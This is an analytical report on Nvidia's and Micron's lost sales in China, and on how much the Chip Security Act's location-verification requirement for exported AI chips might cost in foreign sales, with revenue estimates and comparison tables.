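In December 2025 Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers. His administration eased the licensing rules in January, and Nvidia received its first licence in February. The United States eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

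Each chip sold under the licences had to enter the United States for inspection, where it incurred a 25% tariff, before going to China. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. It also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its 2027 financial year for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments.

Nvidia's H200 sales in China began slowly. The company had earned nothing from its H200 licences when it published its annual report in February 2026, and it did not know whether China would allow any imports. In the quarter from May to July, Chinese customers bought H200s worth less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, or less than $0.9 billion, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, still only 2.2% of its reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

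The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to sales. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials had let in a limited number. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training AI models, and that it wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running them.

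On 17 November Kress, the interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Nvidia's business there was under heightened scrutiny after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, spoke only generally of national security changing the company's market, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may have tired of waiting for Beijing, or may have acted for domestic political reasons. Sales lost after October 2026 therefore can't yet be attributed to a particular cause.

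### What Chinese companies wanted to buy

Chinese technology companies wanted Nvidia's chips even while their government discouraged or blocked purchases. Reuters reported in December 2025 that they had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia then had in stock. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s during 2026, and some chips reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

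Prices are stronger evidence of demand than orders, because a company may order more than it needs if it expects officials to approve only part of the order. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China. These prices come from one person who spoke to Reuters. They partly reflect scarcity, but scarcity would not have made the chips expensive if buyers didn't want them.

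Companies that seriously feared hidden access would be unlikely to pay three times last year's price for a server, particularly one that had passed through intermediaries who had plenty of opportunity to tamper with it. They may have had some concern but accepted the risk because Chinese alternatives could not match the H200, particularly for training. Either way, the companies' own distrust can explain little of the lost revenue, so if distrust was the cause, it was mainly the government's.

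The government also did not keep out all Nvidia products. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, almost twice as much as a year earlier. H200s made up less than $0.9 billion of that, so at least $7.0 billion came from other products, such as gaming and workstation chips that need no licence, or from equipment that Chinese-owned companies use or resell abroad. Nvidia does not report the two separately.

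In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, less powerful graphics cards that comply with the export rules. At sticker price the order was worth over $35 billion, about 15 times the licensed Hopper sales of the latest quarter. Nvidia's revenue from the order could be lower, because large customers rarely pay the sticker price and officials could block these cards as they reportedly blocked the RTX Pro 6000D.

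### Revenue lost while the United States allowed sales

The figures allow a rough two-part estimate of what Nvidia lost in China from August 2025 to October 2026 on chips that Washington had agreed to let it sell.

Kress's forecast of $2 billion to $5 billion in H20 sales covered one quarter, in which Nvidia sold almost none. If demand had continued at the same rate until the end of January 2026, the loss over the two quarters would be $4 billion to $10 billion. The second quarter's figure is extrapolated and probably too high, because customers had less reason to buy H20s once Trump had promised them H200s.

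For the H200, the best starting point is the stock in Hong Kong. Reuters had reported a planned price of about $27,000 per chip, so:

possible H200 loss = 600,000 chips × $27,000 = $16.2 billion

This is an upper limit for that stock because Reuters did not identify its owner. If Nvidia had already sold the chips, the buyer was bearing the loss. The evidence in Nvidia's accounts is mixed. Its licensed sales in China between May and October were no more than about $3.3 billion, enough to pay for about 120,000 chips at $27,000 each. It therefore can't have recorded most of the 600,000 as sales there. Yet it had taken a charge of only $0.4 billion for excess H200s, which is small if it still owned a stock that large.

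The two parts add up to a loss of $4 billion to $26 billion for Nvidia. The low end assumes that it lost nothing on the chips in Hong Kong, and the high end assumes that it lost their full price. Nvidia's total revenue over those five quarters was about $419 billion, so it lost about 1% to 6% of that amount.

The effect on profit was smaller. The tariff alone could have taken about $4 billion of the $16.2 billion. Nvidia was also short of supply, so it could redirect some manufacturing capacity to other customers. In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that customers' forecasts implied its revenue would double in the next financial year, but that it expected growth of only about 70% because it could not make enough. Losing the same orders would have hurt a company with spare capacity much more.

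The range also leaves out products the United States never allowed Nvidia to sell in China, including Blackwell. In August 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if it could offer competitive products. He was campaigning for looser controls, so the figure may be high. But it suggests that export controls cost Nvidia more than the Chinese government's resistance did, even after the licences resumed. In its August 2026 filing Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data centre market, and warned that its absence was helping rivals build their own base of software developers. Losing developers to rivals would hurt Nvidia for longer than losing any single order.

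### The 2023 ban on Micron

Micron's case is simpler because the US government did not restrict the products involved. Micron makes DRAM, which holds data while a computer works on it, and flash memory, which stores data permanently. The CAC opened a review of its products in March 2023 and announced on 21 May that they had failed. It did not describe any flaw, but said the products posed a serious security risk to China's critical information infrastructure, which includes telecoms, transport and finance. It told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them.

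Nobody in Washington was proposing to put governance features such as tracking or remote shutdown into memory chips, and the CAC did not accuse Micron of adding any. Nvidia said the H20 had no such feature either. A seller can therefore lose much of the Chinese market without adding any control to its product, so leaving governance features out of AI chips would not guarantee sales there. The two cases also cannot show how much an actual feature would have added to the loss.

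The day after the ban, Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, expected the company to lose a low- to high-single-digit percentage of total revenue. In June Micron raised its estimate, saying that about half of its sales to customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk. Those customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so roughly 12% of total revenue was at risk.

That is about $1.9 billion a year based on Micron's revenue of $15.5 billion in the year to August 2023, or $3.8 billion based on the previous year's $30.8 billion. Revenue halved between those two years because of a worldwide glut of memory chips, not the ban, which came only about three months before the end of the later year. The glut also sharply reduced sales at Micron's Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix.

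Micron's sales to phone and car makers in China continued, but its sales to data centres did not recover. Micron tried to repair relations, announcing in June 2023 that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan, about $600 million, in its packaging plant in Xi'an. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China but would keep selling to two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them Lenovo. By 2026 Micron had largely given up a market that was growing quickly because of AI, and Samsung, SK Hynix and the Chinese memory makers had taken its place.

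Micron did not publish a figure for the sales it lost. Reuters reported in 2025 that mainland China still provided about 12% of Micron's revenue, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier share of one quarter, which included Hong Kong. The cost to the company fell over time. During the glut of 2023 it had no other buyers for the chips. By August 2026 memory was so scarce that Nvidia complained of "extreme pricing conditions", and Micron could easily sell elsewhere the chips that Chinese data centres would have bought.

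Chinese officials left the Korean companies free to take much of Micron's business, so replacing foreign products with Chinese ones was not their only aim. They may have distrusted American suppliers in particular, or wanted to punish them. Cisco's decline in China is harder to interpret because its main rival there was Chinese.

### Dividing the losses among three causes

The table assigns each amount to a single cause. Where the Chinese government obstructed a sale, the cause listed is the main reason officials gave or the press reported. For the H20 and Micron that reason was security, and for the H200 it was dependence on American technology.

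| Amount | What it covers | Kind of figure | Cause | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | H20s Nvidia could not ship in April 2025 | Company's estimate | Export-control loss | High |
| $8.0 billion | H20 sales, May–July 2025 | Company's forecast | Export-control loss | High for the cause, lower for the amount |
| $4.5 billion | Charge for H20 stock and commitments | Measured cost, overlapping with the lost sales above | Export-control loss | High |
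| $2 billion to $5 billion | H20 sales, August–October 2025 | Company's forecast, less actual sales | Distrust loss | Low |
| $2 billion to $5 billion | H20 sales, November 2025–January 2026 | Extrapolation from the row above | Distrust loss | Very low |
| $0.4 billion | Charge for H200 stock and commitments | Measured cost | Substitution policy | Moderate |
| Up to $16.2 billion | H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | Estimate | Substitution policy | Moderate for the cause, low for the amount |
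| $1.9 billion a year | Micron's sales at risk from the 2023 ban | Calculated from the company's estimate | Distrust loss | Low |

By this division, Nvidia lost at most about $10 billion to distrust, slightly less than the $10.5 billion it lost to the US restriction in the spring and summer of 2025. The loss to distrust could be much smaller. Officials who asked companies why they did not buy Chinese chips were pursuing substitution, even if they also mentioned security. Some customers may have left because they feared another American ban, and Beijing may have been retaliating for Lutnick's remarks or for US restrictions on Chinese companies. Retaliation is not one of the three causes, but it could explain part of every loss that the table assigns to distrust.

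The H200 rows could be wrong in the other direction. A government that believes Washington can disable American chips remotely has good reason to limit how many its companies use, and might publicly describe the limit as reducing dependence. Allowing some H200s for training while reserving everyday AI services for Chinese processors would also make sense as a precaution, because a shutdown would then interrupt research but not those services.

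Chinese officials may have made the accusations out of concern for security, to gain leverage in a trade dispute, or both. The NSA had tampered with exported routers, members of Congress were proposing tracking functions in chips, and China could not inspect every American chip it relied on. The timing is also consistent with a trade motive. The CAC opened its review of Micron a few months after the United States put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on a trade blacklist, and it summoned Nvidia two days after a round of tariff talks in Stockholm.

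## What location checks in exported chips might cost in sales

Nvidia blamed draft American legislation for part of its trouble selling the H20 in China. By early December 2026, the best known of those drafts, the Chip Security Act, was close to becoming law. It would make the US Commerce Department require a check that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden buyers, and location verification is one of the permitted methods. Opponents warn that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. Neither supporters nor opponents appear to have published an estimate of the sales at stake, so any figure has to come from past cases such as Cisco's.

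### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version gave exporters 180 days to add location verification to every covered chip (PolicyRisk, *Chip Security Act*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

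Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet voted on the package, and the final wording could still change.

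The fullest guide to the contents is the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June. It gives the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sold abroad, meaning a reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Three methods qualify by name:

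- Someone visits the data centre periodically and counts the chips.
- An American company, or another firm that the secretary considers reliable, certifies that it can account for all of them.
- The chip answers signals from a trusted server, and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.

The secretary may set different methods for different regions and companies. The rules would apply only to data centre chips outside the United States. The secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it, and some buyers may dislike that record more than the check itself.

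After the H20 affair, many buyers will want to know whether anyone could switch their chips off. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. That claim is too strong, because Huizenga's text provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, a function that disables a chip when it leaves a permitted area, or a change to the hardware. The Act would not order these features, but it would not ban them, and another clause in the same list preserves the secretary's other export-control powers. The secretary could also require "enhanced" mechanisms some years later. A cautious foreign buyer would conclude that the Act does not require a kill switch now but does not rule out a later requirement.

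### What the buyer would notice

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to determine whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The delay does not reveal what the chip is computing.

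Nvidia already has software that collects much more. It announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring a fleet of chips. The program, which Nvidia promised to make open source, sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia wrote that the program could read data but not change how a chip operates, and that Nvidia's chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists readings that include the machine's public internet address, each chip's serial number, software versions, memory use, clock speeds and errors. These describe the machine and how heavily it is being used, but a competitor could still learn from them, for example, when a company was running its chips at full load.

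On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. They will use the tool to prove to auditors from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which chips they have and where. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, about a sixth as many as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia had not given a start date or explained whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

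This change matters for trust because in August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer had defended features that the owner chooses to turn on. One of those features became a condition of purchase for foreign neoclouds within a year of being announced. Any company that now promises a voluntary control will have to explain why it won't make that control mandatory later.

Some policy papers go further than either the bill or Nvidia. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out the signal-timing method. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, proposed two stricter features. With "offline licensing", a chip stops working once it has done the amount of computing its digital licence covers, unless the owner obtains another licence. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data at high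 speed only with a small group of other chips, so the owner can't assemble a very large system. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also discussed licences that expire, and argued that such controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors.

| Feature | What it measures | Who receives the result | Could it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
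| On-site audit (Chip Security Act) | Whether the chips are where they should be | The auditor, and BIS if chips may be missing | No |
| Company's certificate (Chip Security Act) | Whether the company can account for its chips | The Commerce Department | No |
| Signal timing (Chip Security Act) | Approximate location | Whoever runs the server, and BIS if the check fails | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Location, serial numbers, workload, faults | The customer and Nvidia, and BIS in audits | No, according to Nvidia |
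| Offline licensing (RAND) | Amount of computing used | Whoever issues the licences | Yes |
| Fixed set (RAND) | Which chips are connected | Nobody needs to | No, but it limits the size of a system |

Customers would probably object most to offline licensing, because it gives someone abroad the power that the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of having. European customers who want "sovereign" clouds fear that power too. An audit reveals less than Fleet Intelligence, but American inspectors walking through a foreign government's data centre would be more conspicuous than a program running in the background.

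### Claims about lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

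*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026) reported that industry groups also fear the requirement would weaken American sales abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the checks could introduce security weaknesses into the systems that use the chips. If hackers exploited such a weakness, even customers who do not fear the US government would have a reason to leave. These are all claims about risk, and none includes an estimate of lost sales. Nvidia has not separated the effect of the draft bills on its Chinese sales from other causes.

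Supporters expect sales to rise, though none of those cited here estimates by how much. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, officials must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With verification, it says, "American companies can export more chips". In June 2026 three security firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would bring higher sales, faster export approvals and larger contracts, according to a summary of NBC's reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The firms develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports the bill only as a way to make export controls more effective.

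The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives the only official figures, and it does not estimate lost sales. The office estimated that BIS would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total by 2031. It also expected the bill to cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level above which it must flag a burden on business, but it counted only the cost of supplying information for companies that need no export licence. The office does not treat conditions attached to a licence as a legal mandate, so it left out what Nvidia would spend on the checks themselves. It did expect BIS to refuse more licences, but sales lost that way would result from export controls rather than from buyers' distrust.

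### An illustrative estimate

A rough estimate needs three inputs:

loss = foreign revenue from covered chips × share of buyers with an acceptable alternative × share of those who switch because of the feature

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Most of those companies are American and unlikely to stop buying from Nvidia over an American location check, even for their data centres abroad. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. If half of that came from buyers outside the United States and China, foreign revenue from covered chips would be about $95 billion a year at that quarter's rate.

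The switching rates come from the cases after 2013. In Forrester's 2014 survey, 9% of foreign companies had cut spending on American internet services and named spying as a reason, and 26% had cut it over security concerns of some kind. Cisco's orders in China fell by 33% in its worst quarter there. No past case shows what share of buyers had an acceptable alternative, so the table's values for that share are assumptions.

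| Case | Have an acceptable alternative | Switch because of the feature | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 9% | $0.4 billion |
| Middle | 15% | 26% | $3.7 billion |
| High | 30% | 33% | $9.4 billion |

At the latest quarter's pace, Nvidia's total revenue is about $463 billion a year. Lost sales would be about 0.1% of that in the low case, 0.8% in the middle case and 2% in the high case.

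Buyers have to obey a government order, however, even if they have no good alternative. H20 sales fell by 99% after Chinese officials discouraged purchases, even though many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. If governments gave similar instructions to companies that account for a tenth of the $95 billion, Nvidia would lose $9.5 billion a year, about as much as in the high case. Instructions from two or three medium-sized countries could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales as much as widespread unease among private buyers.

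As long as governments don't intervene, the estimated loss depends mainly on whether buyers have an alternative. With the other inputs held at their middle values, raising the share with an alternative from 5% to 30% increases the loss from $1.2 billion to $7.4 billion. Raising the switching rate from 9% to 33% increases it only from $1.3 billion to $4.7 billion. The assumption about foreign revenue matters about as much as the switching rate. The middle loss would be $1.9 billion if a quarter of the $47.5 billion came from abroad, and $5.6 billion if three quarters did.

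The switching rates are rough and could be too low or too high. Forrester counted all foreign companies, including those that had no good alternative to an American supplier. If only half of them had one, the rate among those that could leave was twice as high, and the low and middle results should double. But Forrester's rate could also be too high for the formula, which assumes that a buyer who switches takes all its business elsewhere, because Forrester included companies that only reduced their spending. Cisco's 33% is probably too high for distrust alone, because it includes orders lost to Chinese industrial policy and retaliation.

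The formula also leaves out sales that location checks might win. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. For sellers in those countries, the alternative to a chip with a location check may now be no sale. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, called the new rules "another hurdle" but said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

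Under Huizenga's text, the secretary would also recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the checks. If looser rules added exports worth about 4% of Nvidia's foreign sales, they would offset the loss in the middle case. The supporters' argument is plausible, but it depends on officials approving more exports, and the Congressional Budget Office expects more refusals.

### How far the comparison with 2013 holds

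Customers who learned in 2014 that the NSA had been opening boxes of Cisco equipment had reason to wonder what else the agency was hiding. A location check would be public from the start. Buyers could read the law, examine an open-source program such as Nvidia's, and write limits on the data into their contracts. Their reaction should be milder because they would not later discover that they had been deceived.

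Disclosure also has a commercial cost that secrecy doesn't. Interdiction cost Cisco no sales until newspapers reported it. A public requirement can put off buyers before any chip with the feature ships. Chinese officials cited a draft bill when objecting to Nvidia's H20, which didn't have the feature. Publishing one program's code also doesn't prove that the rest of the chip is harmless, and a buyer who already suspects the US government may take the disclosed check as evidence of an undisclosed one.

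A stronger reason to expect a smaller loss is that a location check reveals less about the buyer. PRISM gave the NSA the contents of people's messages, and the German government dropped Verizon because it feared for its ministries' communications. A signal-timing check yields only an approximate location, which a legitimate buyer has usually already given the seller. Forrester's respondents worried about customer records and intellectual property, so the rates from its survey probably overstate the response to a plain location check. The rates may fit Fleet Intelligence better, because it sends Nvidia a continuous record of how the machines are running. They would be too low for a chip that needs a licence to keep working, since buyers can't prevent a shutdown with encryption.

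Scarcity makes the biggest difference. Telecoms operators could get most of what they needed from Huawei instead of Cisco, whereas Nvidia can't make enough chips for the customers it already has. Those customers' forecast purchases for the next financial year exceed the sales Nvidia expects by more than $100 billion, or about 30% of this year's revenue. Customers may have exaggerated their needs to secure a place in the queue, but even a tenth of that gap would be more than the loss in the high case. As long as the shortage lasts, a chip that one buyer refuses goes to another, so location checks would hardly change Nvidia's sales. The amounts in the table are refused orders, which become lost revenue only when supply catches up with demand.

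Buyers have recently accepted conditions that go well beyond a location check. Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must reportedly join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The loudest complaint has been about losing Chinese customers rather than surveillance. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the reaction "It will definitely hurt business." This is early evidence, since the requirements are only weeks old and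 buyers who resent them now may leave once they have a choice.

Location checks may put few sales at risk in China. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 already assumes no revenue from data centre computing there. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, American law will forbid sales of the newest chips to China for at least 18 months, so export controls would block those sales with or without location checks. Washington still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. If Nvidia resumed these licensed sales at the latest quarter's rate of $2.4 billion, and location checks led Beijing to block the chips completely, Nvidia would lose $9.6 billion a year in sales. However, Beijing was already blocking most of these chips without any such checks.

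Chinese suspicion could also spread to products that the Act doesn't cover. Nvidia's other products brought in at least $7.0 billion from Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2026. Many of these were probably gaming and workstation chips that need no check. If the law led those customers to cut purchases by a third, as Cisco's did, Nvidia would lose about $9.3 billion a year in sales. Micron's ban is a precedent, because the regulator acted against memory chips that nobody had proposed to track.

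### Huawei and other suppliers

Switching to AMD or Google, which designs its own AI chips, would not help a buyer who wanted to avoid the check. Both of these obvious rivals to Nvidia are American, and the Act would also apply to their exported data centre chips if they were powerful enough. In the formula, an acceptable alternative therefore has to come from a company outside the reach of American export rules, which at the end of 2026 mostly means Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers.

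Nvidia's own requirement binds only Nvidia's customers. Until the Act takes effect, a neocloud that dislikes Fleet Intelligence could buy from AMD, in which case Nvidia would lose the sale but the American industry would not. A law that treats all American suppliers alike would remove that disadvantage. This may be one reason Nvidia, whose industry association opposed the bill in March, wrote in November that it looked forward to working with Congress against smuggling.

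Huawei was a much stronger competitor to Cisco in 2014 than it is to Nvidia now. In October 2026 Chinese companies were paying three times the previous year's price for servers with H200s, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips. If Huawei can't meet demand in China, it has little to export. Customers abroad who switched to Huawei would also have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. They could be breaking American export rules too, as the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 about the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

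Many buyers who distrust the US government also distrust China's. Several European governments have restricted Huawei's equipment in their mobile networks, so they are unlikely to see its chips as a safe way to avoid American surveillance. Governments on good terms with China may feel differently. For these reasons, the low case, in which 5% of foreign buyers have an acceptable alternative, seems closest to the situation in late 2026.

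That could change within a few years. The American restrictions would reserve more of the Chinese market for Huawei, giving it revenue and experience, but the MATCH Act would make it harder for Chinese factories to expand. If Huawei began exporting in quantity despite this, the share of buyers with an alternative might rise towards the 30% of the high case. Nvidia's shortage might also have ended by then, in which case refused orders would become lost sales.

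Huizenga's text allows for this possibility. The commerce secretary would have to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips were. The secretary could waive the checks if they placed an "undue burden on United States competitiveness" and conflicted with national security, and if other export-control powers had failed to deal with the foreign competition. Congress would have to receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before any waiver. That analysis could be the first official estimate of what location checks cost in sales.
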